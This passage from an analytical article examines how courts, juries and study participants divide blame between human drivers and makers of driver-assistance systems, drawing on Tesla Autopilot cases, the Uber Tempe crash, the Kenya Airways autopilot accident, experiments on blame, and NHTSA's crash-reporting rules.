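| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's compensation | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages limited to the amount of compensation | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
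| Punitive damages removed | $42.6 million | Nothing | $42.6 million |
| Judgment for Tesla | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The court could also order a new trial without deciding that Tesla was blameless. Tesla argues that if the evidence for even one of the claimants' theories was insufficient, the whole verdict must be set aside, because nobody can tell which theory the jury accepted. This argument may be more promising than the claim that McGee was the only cause, since the appeal judges would need to find only one weak theory among several.

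### Why Banner's estate could not seek punishment

Five months before the Key Largo verdict, the Florida District Court of Appeal decided that Banner's estate could not ask a jury for punitive damages. Florida's statute allows them for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, but the state's courts read it strictly, requiring conduct as bad as the negligence needed for a manslaughter conviction.

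The court took its definition of this level of negligence from the instructions that Florida judges give juries in criminal trials. The defendant must have consciously followed a course of conduct that they knew, or reasonably should have known, was likely to cause death or great bodily injury. The conduct must also show something like reckless disregard for human life. For a carmaker, the question is whether the company showed that disregard in designing and marketing the car.

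The leading example is a 1986 Florida Supreme Court decision involving Chrysler. A woman died when the fuel tank of the car she was sitting in exploded after another vehicle hit it from behind. A jury awarded $3 million in punitive damages, but the court overturned the award. Because the exploding fuel tank did not meet the standard for punitive damages, it was always going to be hard to win them over a driving aid that missed a crossing truck.

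Banner's estate relied on eight similar incidents, warnings from federal agencies and evidence from Cummings, who also appeared as a witness in that case and said that Tesla had caused the death in as many as twenty ways. The appeal judges were not persuaded, finding that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art", that it met industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misusing it.

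The warnings mattered because the manslaughter standard depends partly on the company's attitude. A company that tells all drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and avoid roads with cross-traffic does not look indifferent to their lives. Banner had to accept such a message before he could use Autosteer. The same message can hurt a maker on other questions, but knowing about a danger and warning drivers of it falls far short of manslaughter.

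The word "likely" also favours makers. Even a badly flawed driving aid will complete most journeys safely, so death is very unlikely on any single trip. But across hundreds of thousands of cars, a rare failure may be almost certain to kill someone eventually. The court did not say whether "likely" refers to a single trip or to all the cars together. If it refers to a single trip, hardly any mass-produced car would be dangerous enough to meet the standard.

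### How both outcomes can stand

The two outcomes conflict less than they seem to, because the Delray Beach ruling was only about punitive damages. The court did not find that Autopilot was free of defects or that Banner caused his own death, and his estate's claim for compensation continued until the parties settled. Similarly, an appeal court could remove all $200 million of the Key Largo punitive award and leave the 33 per cent finding in place.

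The two rulings do conflict on punitive damages, however. Tesla told Judge Bloom that the Delray Beach ruling involved materially identical facts and that a federal court applying Florida law had to follow it. She disagreed for two reasons. First, the state judges were deciding whether the estate could add a claim for punitive damages, at an early stage when the evidence was less developed. Second, her case included evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it, and that other makers had avoided it.

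Her strongest argument is about the remedy. The state court's remark about technology "that did not exist" fairly answers a demand that the car recognise crossing trucks, but it is a poor answer to a demand for a geofence, which Tesla was able to build. After the Williston crash, federal investigators recommended restricting such systems to suitable roads, and by the time of the Key Largo trial the claimants had an expert ready to testify that Tesla could have done so.

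Her other distinctions are less convincing. Banner's estate had relied on federal warnings and earlier crashes to show that Tesla knew of the dangers, yet she thought the Delray Beach record seemed to contain no such evidence. The appeal judges also reversed the trial judge without discussing in detail his criticism of the missing road restriction, or of Tesla's choice to monitor drivers through the steering wheel instead of with a camera. The estate had less evidence at that early stage of the case, but it also had less to prove, because a claimant needs only a reasonable basis to add a claim for punitive damages and needs clear and convincing evidence to win one.

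Another difference is that Banner was a driver who had agreed to Tesla's conditions, while Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing beside a parked car. Judge Bloom did not base her ruling on this, but it may have influenced the jury. It also affects how much weight the warnings carry, because they could not protect a pedestrian from a driver who ignored them.

The Washington Legal Foundation goes further and argues that punitive damages should be unavailable whenever someone else is primarily responsible for the injury. That rule would be strange, because a company can be reckless and still be less to blame than an even more reckless driver, and the percentages already keep it from paying that driver's share of the compensation. The foundation has a stronger argument that complying with industry standards counts against punitive damages, since the Supreme Court of Florida has said something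 similar about a drug company.

### A pedal pressed to the floor

In another case in 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, investigators found that the driver "overrode" Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

McGee had also overridden his car's speed control, and a jury still held Tesla partly responsible. But he never pressed the accelerator more than 20 per cent of the way, and both sides agreed that Autopilot remained engaged to some degree as he approached the junction, so a jury could believe he was still relying on it. That is much harder to argue for a driver who had pressed the accelerator to the floor.

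Still, the finding shows what happened to the controls, not who was at fault. Drivers sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake. A claimant might argue that drivers make that mistake more easily when they have been resting their feet while the car controls its speed, or that the car should not have delivered full power with a house in front of it. The claimant would need evidence for either argument, and the maker would reply that drivers must be able to override the car. Tesla made that reply after the Key Largo crash, when it said no car would have stopped while its driver was "telling it to 'go.'"

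### The operator prosecuted in Tempe

A criminal court cannot divide guilt by percentage between a driver and a company. It decides only whether each defendant is guilty of the charges a prosecutor chooses to bring. In the best-known criminal case about an automated car, the only defendant was the person behind the wheel.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software had been driving for about 19 minutes. The company employed an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit behind the wheel and take over if the software made a mistake, but the NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

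The NTSB also found many failings at Uber. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. It had also programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, and relied on the operator to handle any emergency in the meantime. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

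In March 2019 a county prosecutor said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death.

No court considered whether Uber had committed a crime, and because the operator pleaded guilty, no court had to decide how much Uber's choices should count in her favour. The outcome therefore doesn't establish that she was to blame and the company was not. In a civil trial, Uber would probably have had to pay for her carelessness as well as its own, because she was doing her job at the time. It would also have had to explain why it expected one person to watch an almost uneventful road for hours and then react in a second or two.

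Vasquez's inattention is harder to excuse than McGee's because Uber was paying her to watch the road, while he had bought a car to help him drive. But her being paid to watch also makes Uber's supervision of her more important. Tesla could not supervise McGee in person, though it did have a record of his strikeouts.

### An older rule about autopilots

Courts had considered a human's duty to supervise an automatic system long before cars could steer themselves. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), a federal court in Ohio ruled on a mid-air collision between a small private plane and an Army plane flying on autopilot. It held that the people in charge of a plane under "robot control" still had to keep a proper and constant lookout for other aircraft.

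The reasoning in *Brouse* fits driver assistance well. Under it, neither Banner nor McGee could defend himself by saying that the machine was in control. The Key Largo jury assigned McGee 67 per cent of the blame, which is consistent with that reasoning.

The decision is much less useful for judging makers. The claim was against the United States, which was responsible for its own pilot, so the court had no reason to ask whether the autopilot's designer should share the blame. An autopilot of the 1940s could also only hold a course and a height. It could not detect other planes, and no sensible pilot would have expected it to avoid one. McGee's car detected the Tahoe and could brake by itself. A driver is still wrong to stop looking, but it is easier to understand why he might, and the company that sold him the car may have helped lead him to think he could.

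### What settlements hide

Tesla has settled most of the serious claims that courts did not dismiss. Marquette Law School gives the example of a driver named Huang, who died when his car hit a concrete barrier while he was playing a game on his phone. Tesla settled with his family on the eve of trial for an undisclosed sum. In 2026 it also settled lawsuits over a crash into a fire truck and a pedestrian's death, so no jury will apportion fault by percentage for any of these crashes.

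A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it wants to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or the release of internal documents. The claimants may settle because they need the money soon. An outsider who knows neither the amount nor the evidence cannot tell which of these reasons mattered. Even in the Key Largo case, McGee's settlement with the victims is confidential, so the public does not know how much he paid of his 67 per cent share of their loss, which came to about $86 million.

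The cases that reach a jury are not a representative sample either. A defendant has good reason to settle a case it is likely to lose, and a judge may dismiss a very weak one. The cases left are those whose value the two sides disagree about. If Tesla had accepted the $60 million settlement offer, there would have been no verdict assigning it 33 per cent of the blame, and its record in Autopilot trials would look much better. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Tesla's earlier lawsuits over self-driving features had ended without a trial, but Marquette Law School describes an earlier trial over a fatal crash, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury assigned Tesla no blame.

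The Key Largo verdict shows that a jury can hear a driver admit he wasn't looking, find him mostly at fault and still make the manufacturer pay. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) described it as a warning that blaming the driver may no longer work as a defence. The verdict does not show that a third is a manufacturer's usual share. The wide spread of answers in Votruba's experiment suggests that other jurors could have heard the same evidence and chosen 10 or 50 per cent, and one jury's figure does not bind the next.

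The case over McGee's crash is also only indirect evidence about a handover made seconds before a crash. McGee had engaged Autopilot well before the junction, and the argument was mostly about his foot on the accelerator, his phone and the warnings he had ignored over three months. Banner's case was much closer to a last-second handover, but it never reached a jury.

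## Are people blamed for crashes they could not have prevented?

They often are. In experiments, people put most of the blame for a crash on the driver of a partly automated car, even when they accept that the driver had little chance of avoiding it. Real crashes differ in many ways at once, so researchers give hundreds of people the same short story, change one detail and see whether people assign blame differently.

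### Two drivers and one pedestrian

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) wrote stories about a car with two drivers. The main driver drives, while the standby driver watches and can override a mistake. Either can be a person or a machine.

In one story, a driver named Hank is travelling along a mountain road at the speed limit. He rounds a bend, sees a pedestrian walking in his lane and brakes, but the brakes fail. He could swerve into the empty other lane without hurting anyone, but he decides not to. The car's software could override him and change lanes, but it doesn't, and the car kills the pedestrian. The researchers called this a missed intervention, because the standby driver, here the software, failed to correct the main driver's mistake. In a wrong intervention, the main driver rightly stays in lane and the standby driver swerves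 into a pedestrian, so only the standby driver is at fault.

American participants, recruited online, scored each driver from 0 to 100 on how blameworthy they were and how far they had caused the death. The answers to the two questions were so alike that the researchers combined them. The first study had 786 participants and gave these average scores:

| Main driver | Standby driver | Missed intervention: main | Missed intervention: standby | Wrong intervention: main | Wrong intervention: standby |
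|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 74 | 74 | 21 | 84 |
| Person | Machine | 78 | 53 | 19 | 84 |
| Machine | Person | 57 | 73 | 16 | 87 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 | 22 | 81 |

When only the standby driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver heavily, and about equally whether it was a person or a machine. When both drivers made mistakes, participants blamed two people equally and two machines almost equally. When a person and a machine shared the driving and both made mistakes, the machine's blame rating was 15 to 24 points lower than the person's.

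The arrangement closest to a handover is the one in which a person drives and a machine stands by, because the person acts first and the machine then has the last chance to prevent the death. When both made a mistake, the machine's blame score was lower in this arrangement than in any other, at 53, although the last clear chance rule would blame it most there. A second study, with 779 participants, found much the same, with scores of 73 for the person and 49 for the machine. Participants did not seem to blame the machine more for having the last chance.

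Hank's case differs from the Delray Beach crash because Hank never hands over control. At Delray Beach, the car's emergency braking was on standby while Banner drove, much like the software in Hank's car. When Banner turned on Autosteer, the machine became the main driver and he became the standby. In the first study, swapping these roles lowered the person's score only from 78 to 73 and raised the machine's from 53 to 57. If observers of real crashes react the same way, a driver who hands over control just before a crash avoids very little of the blame.

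### How large is the difference?

Awad and Levine (2020), the published version of this research, added two studies that used only missed interventions and presented them as newspaper articles. Among 375 people recruited online, the person scored about 11 points higher than the machine, compared with about 17 in each of the first two studies. The polling company YouGov then showed the articles to 2,000 people chosen to represent the American population, and the difference fell to 2.6 points.

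Awad and Levine fairly count this as a replication, because the difference was statistically reliable and ran in the same direction in 33 of 40 demographic groups. But the difference was very small, at 2.6 points. Votruba found that people dividing responsibility prefer multiples of ten, so a gap that size could easily disappear when jurors round their answers. The researchers warned that juries would be too lenient with carmakers and that federal safety rules might have to make up for it, but that warning has the least support in the sample most like a jury pool.

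Another study gave the drivers a choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The 2018 version reported no reliable difference between people and machines in these dilemmas. The published version left out the participants who had rated the software's programmer, used a simpler statistical model and reported a difference of 3.6 points. So the effect seems weak when it's unclear what the right action would have been.

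The scores are also not shares of fault, because participants rated each driver separately and the two figures can add up to more than 100. Converted to shares, Hank's 78 and the software's 53 come to about 59 and 41 per cent, which is slightly less blame for the driver than in the Key Largo verdict. That comparison is very loose, though, because Hank saw the pedestrian and decided not to swerve, while George McGee was looking for his phone. Most people would judge a deliberate choice to run someone over more harshly than a moment's inattention, so Hank's score may be too high to tell us much about ordinary drivers.

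### Why the machine's blame fell

Sharing the car with a person seems to have lowered the machine's score. Two machines that made the same pair of mistakes scored about 68 each. When a person replaced one of them, the remaining machine scored 57 as main driver or 53 as standby. In the second study, a fully automated car scored 76, while a machine that shared the driving with a person scored 60 as main driver and 49 as standby. The software made the same mistake in all these stories by staying in its lane.

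Participants blamed software heavily when it swerved into someone, so they weren't generally lenient towards machines. When Awad and colleagues asked them to rate each driver's competence, they rated people and machines about equally, whether they were asked before or after the crash story.

Awad and Levine leave the reason open, but mention research suggesting that people would rather explain an event by someone's voluntary act than by a physical cause. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, a press release about the study, suggests that the public does not yet see a car run by AI as an independent agent. Neither idea is enough alone, because if participants had thought of software as just a mechanism, they should also have excused the fully automated car, which they gave a score of 76. Perhaps people look first for a human mistake and blame the machine mainly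 when they can't find one. That would fit the scores, but the experiments did not test it.

The second study also included an ordinary car with no automation. When its driver failed to swerve, participants still gave the car or its maker 36 points, presumably because the brakes had failed. When the car had standby software that could have saved the pedestrian but did not, the score was 49, only 13 points higher.

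### Blame without the ability to act

Hank could have saved the pedestrian, so his score doesn't show how people treat someone who could not. The case of the fully automated car is more helpful, because Hank was only a passenger and could not override the software. Participants gave him 33 points when the car failed to swerve and 30 when it swerved into someone. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may see a passenger as accepting some responsibility just by getting in.

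Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, looked directly at drivers' ability to prevent a crash. In their story, a driver named Robyn is supervising a car that has driven itself without trouble for a long time. The car then meets a situation it cannot handle and prompts Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes.

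The researchers wrote five versions. In one, Robyn is paying full attention. In the other four, Robyn is distracted for a short or a long time. The distraction is either deliberate (choosing a podcast or reading the news on the car's screen) or unintentional (thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday). Each of 250 licensed drivers read one version, and the analysis left out 12 who failed attention checks. Participants rated how aware Robyn was of the situation, whether Robyn could take control successfully, and how responsible Robyn, the car and its maker each were.

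Participants understood that distraction made Robyn less aware of the road and less able to take over, but they still held a distracted Robyn more responsible than an attentive one. How able they thought Robyn was had no measurable effect on the responsibility score. They also did not shift blame to the car or its maker. In the researchers' statistical model, the car's responsibility score was about 65 points below the driver's, and the maker's was about 56 points below.

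That gap is much larger than in Hank's case, perhaps partly because of how the story ends. The car had asked for help and Robyn had failed to give it, so Robyn's failure was the last thing participants read about. Robyn's case also involved a request to take over from the car. A driver who has just handed over control has received no such request, so we can't assume that people would blame that driver as heavily.

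More surprisingly, participants blamed Robyn about as much for daydreaming as for deliberately reading the news. A person can decide not to read, but often doesn't notice daydreaming until it has already happened. The length of the distraction made no reliable difference either. (The researchers' summary of the long daydream says it lasted "a few seconds", just like the short one, so participants may not have noticed any difference in length.)

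When explaining their scores, many participants also said that Robyn had chosen to buy or use the car, should have expected the automation to fail, and was supposed to supervise it. Some pointed to the manual. The few who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, gave Robyn less of the responsibility. Most participants had little or no experience of driving such a car. The researchers had not told them how badly people supervise automation, so we don't know whether that information would have changed their minds.

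### Ambulance crews who would blame themselves

In these experiments, people judged a stranger. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) instead surveyed 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, about a crash in a vehicle they might one day work in. The vehicle was a future ambulance that would drive itself, with nobody on board needing to touch the wheel or pedals.

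For a crash on a routine journey, 21 of the 34 staff said the crew on board would be most responsible. Eight chose the driving system or its maker, and five chose the fire department. For an emergency journey, the figures were 19, nine and six. The staff trusted the ambulance less in an emergency and felt more anxious about it, but 30 of them named the same party both times. The 18 who chose the crew for both journeys assigned the crew, on average, about 85 per cent of the responsibility.

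This survey was small and covered a single station, and the respondents were thinking about their professional duties. An ambulance crew is responsible for its patient however the vehicle is driven, so it may well feel responsible for the driving too. Some respondents also resented the idea that the driver could be held responsible for a crash that happened while the system was driving, and one said they would not use automated driving at all under those terms.

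### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, blaming the human protects the system and the company behind it.

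The Tempe case fits this description fairly well, because prosecutors charged the operator rather than Uber, even though the operator had at most a few seconds to correct the software's mistake. The scores for Robyn fit it too.

Hank's scores fit only in part, so it is slightly misleading to say that the person absorbs the machine's blame. In the second study, the driver of an ordinary car who failed to swerve scored 76. When a machine shared the driving and made the same mistake, the person scored 73 as main driver and 70 as standby. The person was therefore blamed about as much as if there had been no machine, while the machine was blamed less than it would have been on its own.

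In other studies, people put more of the blame on makers. Beckers and colleagues cite several studies in which people shifted responsibility to a fully automated car or its maker when the driver had no switch, wheel or pedals to override the car. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi cite Li and colleagues' finding that people hold makers and governments more responsible when an automated car causes a crash than when a human driver does. They also cite Zhai and colleagues' finding that people hold humans less responsible as automation increases, partly because they think the humans have less control. When Hank's software swerved into a pedestrian, the software scored 84 and Hank, who had done nothing wrong, scored 19.

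These results are consistent if people care more about whether the driver had a means of stepping in than about whether there was time to use it. A driver with a steering wheel and one second to use it gets most of the blame, while a passenger without controls gets some, but much less than the machine. The moral crumple zone would then describe driver assistance well, because the person always has a wheel, but not self-driving cars without controls. The ambulance survey is an exception, since many of the staff blamed a crew that wouldn't need to drive, though their profession may explain that.

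The idea also describes a tendency and can't predict a particular verdict. McGee was the nearest human in the Key Largo crash, but the jury still assigned Tesla a third of the fault.

### What a driver can do in a few seconds

To judge whether the blame is fair, we need to know what the person could have done. Beckers and colleagues define ability as the competence, skill and opportunity to act, including enough time. A driver who takes over has to see the danger, choose a response and carry it out. A driver who has stopped watching the road must also work out where the other vehicles are and what the car is doing. Drivers can fail by braking too late or by swerving into another lane without looking.

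No single takeover time applies to every driver. Experiments that Beckers and colleagues cite examined how traffic, mental load and tasks other than driving affect a takeover, including how well people drive once they have control. The Delray Beach figures show how much the time matters, since hard braking had to start about 2.2 seconds before impact. The takeover times in this table are illustrations, not measurements:

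| If the driver needs this long to take over | The takeover must start this long before impact | Distance from the trailer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 3.7 seconds | 114 m |
| 3 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 160 m |
| 5 seconds | 7.2 seconds | 222 m |
| 8 seconds | 10.2 seconds | 314 m |

A driver who needed three seconds to take over would probably have had to start more than two seconds before the truck reached Banner's path, and one who needed eight seconds would have had to start before Autosteer was on.

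The alert in McGee's car came about 1.65 seconds before impact. If he had reacted to it in 1.5 seconds, he would have had about 4 m left to brake, and the car would have hit the Tahoe at about 59 mph instead of 62. Blaming him for failing to stop would make no sense if the alert had been his first chance to act, but he could have seen the junction much earlier.

Supervising a machine also makes people less ready to take over from it. Beckers and colleagues write that some drivers turn to something else, such as a phone, while others keep facing the road but find the task so monotonous that their minds wander without their noticing. According to Streetsblog USA's *How Automakers Can Stop Humans From Over Relying on Automated Safety Tech* (2022), the NTSB has named such complacency as a major factor in several crashes of partly automated cars.

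Like the research that the NTSB cited after Delray Beach, this evidence is mainly about people who have been supervising for some time. Robyn's car had driven itself for a long time in every version of the story, and Hank never handed over control, so neither experiment tested the first seconds after a handover. A driver who was steering a moment ago should know the road better than one who has been watching for an hour, which makes failing to act harder to excuse. But that driver may be checking the display to confirm that the system has engaged, or may relax at once because it has always worked before.

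### The autopilot that never engaged

A person can also lose the ability to act by being wrong about who has control. On the dark, stormy night of 5 May 2007, a Kenya Airways Boeing 737 took off from Douala, Cameroon, for Nairobi. Less than two minutes later it crashed into a mangrove swamp, killing all 114 people on board. *Beyond Redemption* (Lacagnina, 2010) reconstructs the flight using the report of Cameroon's official inquiry.

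The plane tended to roll slightly to the right, which the captain corrected by hand at first but then stopped correcting. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 737-8AL 5Y-KYA, Saturday 5 May 2007* reports that nobody was at the controls for 55 seconds. During that time, 42 seconds after take-off according to FlightGlobal, the captain called "OK, command", meaning that he was engaging the autopilot. Flight data confirmed that someone had pressed the button, but the autopilot did not engage, probably because one of the pilots was pushing forward on a control column at the same moment.

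A display in front of the pilots showed that the autopilot was off. The first officer, who should have checked it, said nothing. Over the next 40 seconds, the plane's bank to the right grew from 11 degrees to 34. The pilots changed the selected heading, which would have turned the plane if the autopilot had been on, and adjusted the altimeter setting on the same screen that showed the plane tilting.

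A warning of the steep bank then sounded, and the captain seemed surprised. He moved the controls erratically and pressed the autopilot button again four seconds after the warning. It engaged this time, but only in a limited mode that would reduce the bank to 30 degrees and not follow the selected heading. Lacagnina reports the inquiry's view that the captain did not understand how the plane was now behaving. He kept moving the controls and pushed the rudder to the right, which sent the plane into a spiral dive. The first officer tried to roll left while the captain held the controls to the right. The plane crashed 23 seconds after the warning.

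The captain seems to have twice experienced mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which functions of a system are active. He first acted as if the autopilot were flying the plane when it was off, and later as if it would do more than its mode allowed. However, *B738, vicinity Douala Cameroon, 2007*, a summary of the investigation, notes that investigators could not determine whether the pilots knew the autopilot was off. The captain had also let go of the controls some 15 seconds before he called for the autopilot, so a belief that it was on can't explain the whole lapse.

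The crew could physically have prevented the crash. Boeing's simulation showed that a pilot who was not disoriented could easily have levelled the wings even when the warning sounded. But the captain had no reason to fly the plane himself while he believed the autopilot was flying it. He may still deserve blame for that belief, because it was part of his job to check, and he could have done so with a glance at the display.

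Cameroon Civil Aviation Authority's *Declaration of the minister of state, minister of Transport* explains that the inquiry, like the NTSB, did not apportion fault. The inquiry named the pilots' disorientation and failure to scan their instruments as the probable cause, with poor coordination and confusion over the autopilot among the contributing factors. It also thought that Kenya Airways should not have paired a domineering captain, whose flying and decision-making examiners had repeatedly criticised, with a timid first officer. The airline disputed parts of the report. Capital FM's *Kenya Airways faults 2007 crash report* (2010) quotes its objection that its procedures did require pilots to confirm that the autopilot had engaged.

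Drivers can become confused in the same way, and they have far less training than pilots. A driver may press a button, take a chime for confirmation and let go of the wheel, or may not realise that pressing the accelerator has stopped the cruise control from braking. McGee's car displayed a warning about the latter. Whether an on-screen message is enough depends partly on who is reading it. Two professional pilots missed theirs for 40 seconds, so a carmaker can't safely assume that an ordinary driver will notice one.

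### Blame for the choice to hand over

All this could be too generous to drivers. Someone who turns on automatic steering where it doesn't belong, and then stops watching, may be unable to prevent a crash in the final seconds, but only because of those earlier choices. Salmond's drunk cart driver was in the same position, and nobody would excuse him. Robyn's critics argued similarly that Robyn had chosen to use the car and should have expected it to fail.

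We can't tell whether the driver was at fault by looking only at the final seconds. Banner's decision to use Autosteer on that road was a mistake even if nobody could have stopped the car once the trailer blocked the lane.

But the argument supports blame for the choice, and how much blame depends on what the driver could have known when making it. A drunk driver knows that drink slows reactions, but many drivers don't know how quickly supervising a machine can dull their attention. Beckers and colleagues suspect that the public is largely unaware of this. A driver who has read that a road is unsuitable has been warned about the road, but perhaps not about how hard it is to keep watching it.

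Participants were also probably not reasoning this carefully. Distraction changed how much they blamed Robyn, but it should have made no difference if they blamed Robyn only for choosing to use the car, because Robyn made that choice in every version. If they had blamed Robyn for choosing to look away, the daydreaming driver should have got less blame than the one reading the news, but did not. The researchers also never varied the road or told participants it was unsuitable, so their results do not show how people would judge a driver who handed over control in the wrong place.

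The same argument applies to the maker, which had more time and much better data than the driver for foreseeing the failure. Anyone who traces the blame back from the last seconds to earlier choices has to consider the maker's choices as well as the driver's.

Two drivers turn on the same system on the same unsuitable road and look down for eight seconds. A truck pulls out in front of one of them, who has two seconds to react and crashes. The other looks up to an empty road. Both made the same mistake, and although only the first will have to pay for any damage, that driver's character and judgement seem no worse. Failing to stop in those two seconds adds nothing to the first driver's fault, because nobody could have stopped in time.

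## How is it proved who was in control at each second?

Judging what a driver or a machine could have done in the last seconds before a crash requires a reliable record of those seconds. The best evidence usually comes from the car, because drivers' accounts are often unreliable. After the Key Largo crash, George McGee told police, perhaps sincerely, that he hit the brakes as soon as he sat up, but the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida treated it as undisputed that he did not brake before striking the Tahoe.

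### What a car records

A car with driver assistance can record the state of each automated function, the positions of the pedals, the force on the steering wheel, any warnings it gave, the objects its sensors detected and video from its cameras. A pedal reading shows what the driver's foot did but not where the driver was looking. Comparing the log of detected objects with the video helps an investigator judge what the software missed.

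After the crash, McGee's car compressed this data into a package Tesla calls a snapshot and sent it wirelessly to the company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla can turn a snapshot into an "augmented video" showing what the car's systems were detecting, processing and commanding.

To build a second-by-second record, an investigator puts all these entries on one clock and counts back from the impact. Some entries record a distance instead of a time, so the investigator uses the car's speed to convert them. At 62 mph, McGee's car covered about 91 feet (28 m) every second.

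| Seconds before impact | Distance from the Tahoe | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 66.1 | Not recorded | Alert that the cruise control will not brake |
| 3.8 | 350 feet (107 m) | Radar detects the Tahoe, according to the claimants |
| 1.9 | 170 feet (52 m) | Augmented video shows the car detecting a vehicle |
| 1.65 | 150 feet (46 m) | Autopilot switches itself off and shows a visual alert |
| 1.3 | 116 feet (35 m) | Augmented video shows the car detecting a pedestrian |

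The car logged times for the two alerts. The other times are estimates that assume a steady 62 mph. The radar distance comes from the claimants' request for sanctions, and the two distances from the video come from Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*.

The court's choice of which detection to rely on matters a great deal. With the hard braking assumed earlier, the car needed about 55 m to stop. If it had braked when the radar detected the Tahoe, it would have stopped with some 50 m to spare, but if it had waited for the detection in the video, it would have hit the Tahoe at about 15 mph. However, a radar echo can come from a road sign as well as a parked car, so the claimants would also need to show how the software interpreted the echo.

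### Engaged but not in control

A log entry showing Autopilot as "engaged" does not settle who was in control, because Autopilot includes both the cruise control and Autosteer. McGee's foot on the accelerator overrode the cruise control but not Autosteer. If he had lifted his foot, the cruise control would have gone back to its set speed.

The claimants complained that Tesla had wrongly told the court Autopilot was not engaged before the crash. Both sides later accepted that it was at least partly engaged, but still disagreed about whether the pedal had disabled the automatic emergency braking.

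That disagreement shows why a log of what the car did may not be enough. The emergency braking and the collision warning could both work at up to 90 mph, but neither activated. If pressing the accelerator had turned the braking off, the car behaved as designed and the argument is about the design. If the braking was available but failed to respond, the claimants' complaint is that it malfunctioned. An investigator needs a separate entry for each function, showing whether it was available, active or overridden.

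### Thirty seconds and five seconds

Regulators and makers who count crashes need a simpler rule, so they use a time window. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires makers to report certain crashes if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. The order took effect on 16 June 2025, and NHTSA was still using the 30-second window in a 2026 filing.

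For driver-assistance systems, the maker has five days to report a crash if someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, or an airbag goes off. Under the order, a system also counts as engaged if it rejected or aborted someone's attempt to hand over control. The data would therefore include a driver who pressed the button and wrongly believed that the car had taken over, as the Kenya Airways captain may have believed of his autopilot.

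NHTSA collects these reports to find crashes worth investigating for possible defects. A wide window suits that purpose because it misses fewer relevant crashes, and investigators can discard the irrelevant reports.

In its Autopilot crash statistics, Tesla counted any crash where the system had switched off within five seconds before impact, according to the company's rule quoted in InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021*. Tesla kept the five-second window for its newer statistics on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is driver assistance despite its name. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* reports Tesla's explanation that the window allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control.

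Tesla uses these figures to compare collision rates with the system on and off, which calls for a narrower window than NHTSA's. Too long a window adds crashes that drivers caused well after taking over to the system's total, while too short a window leaves out crashes that began while the system was driving. Five seconds is a reasonable compromise, but a distracted driver may need longer to regain control.

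| What happened | NHTSA's 30 seconds | Tesla's five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| System on at impact | Counted | Counted |
| System switches itself off 1.65 seconds before impact | Counted | Counted |
| Driver takes over 8 seconds before impact | Counted | Not counted |
| Driver tries to engage the system 1 second before impact and it refuses | Counted | Apparently not counted |
| Driver takes over 40 seconds before impact | Not counted | Not counted |

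The table assumes that each crash is serious enough to count. Neither window determines who was at fault. A driver might take over on a clear road, drive normally for 20 seconds and then crash after running a red light. NHTSA would receive a report even though the system had nothing to do with the crash. Or a system might steer onto the wrong side of a divided road, and the driver might take over and hit someone 40 seconds later while looking for a way off. The system would have created the danger, but the crash would fall outside both windows. Koopman has many objections to Tesla's comparisons but agrees that a safety statistic should include crashes regardless of who caused them.

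### Less than a second before impact

In June 2022, the federal regulator reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. Some critics suspected that Tesla had designed it to switch off so that the company could blame the driver.

The finding does not show that. A system may switch off because it can't handle a situation, and that often becomes clear only when a collision is very close. Switching off so late also wouldn't keep a crash out of either set of figures. But the finding does show that the system's state at impact is a poor test of responsibility, because the driver may have had less than a second to act.

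The earlier seconds usually matter more. NHTSA studied 143 crashes in detail before closing its investigation. For 109 of them, it had enough data to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for more than ten in 19 of those. Those drivers had a chance to act, whatever Autopilot did at the end. However, NHTSA also concluded that Autopilot's design had not kept drivers sufficiently engaged before a recall in 2023, so the same data can support a case against the maker. For the other 34 crashes, even NHTSA lacked the data to measure how long the hazard was visible.

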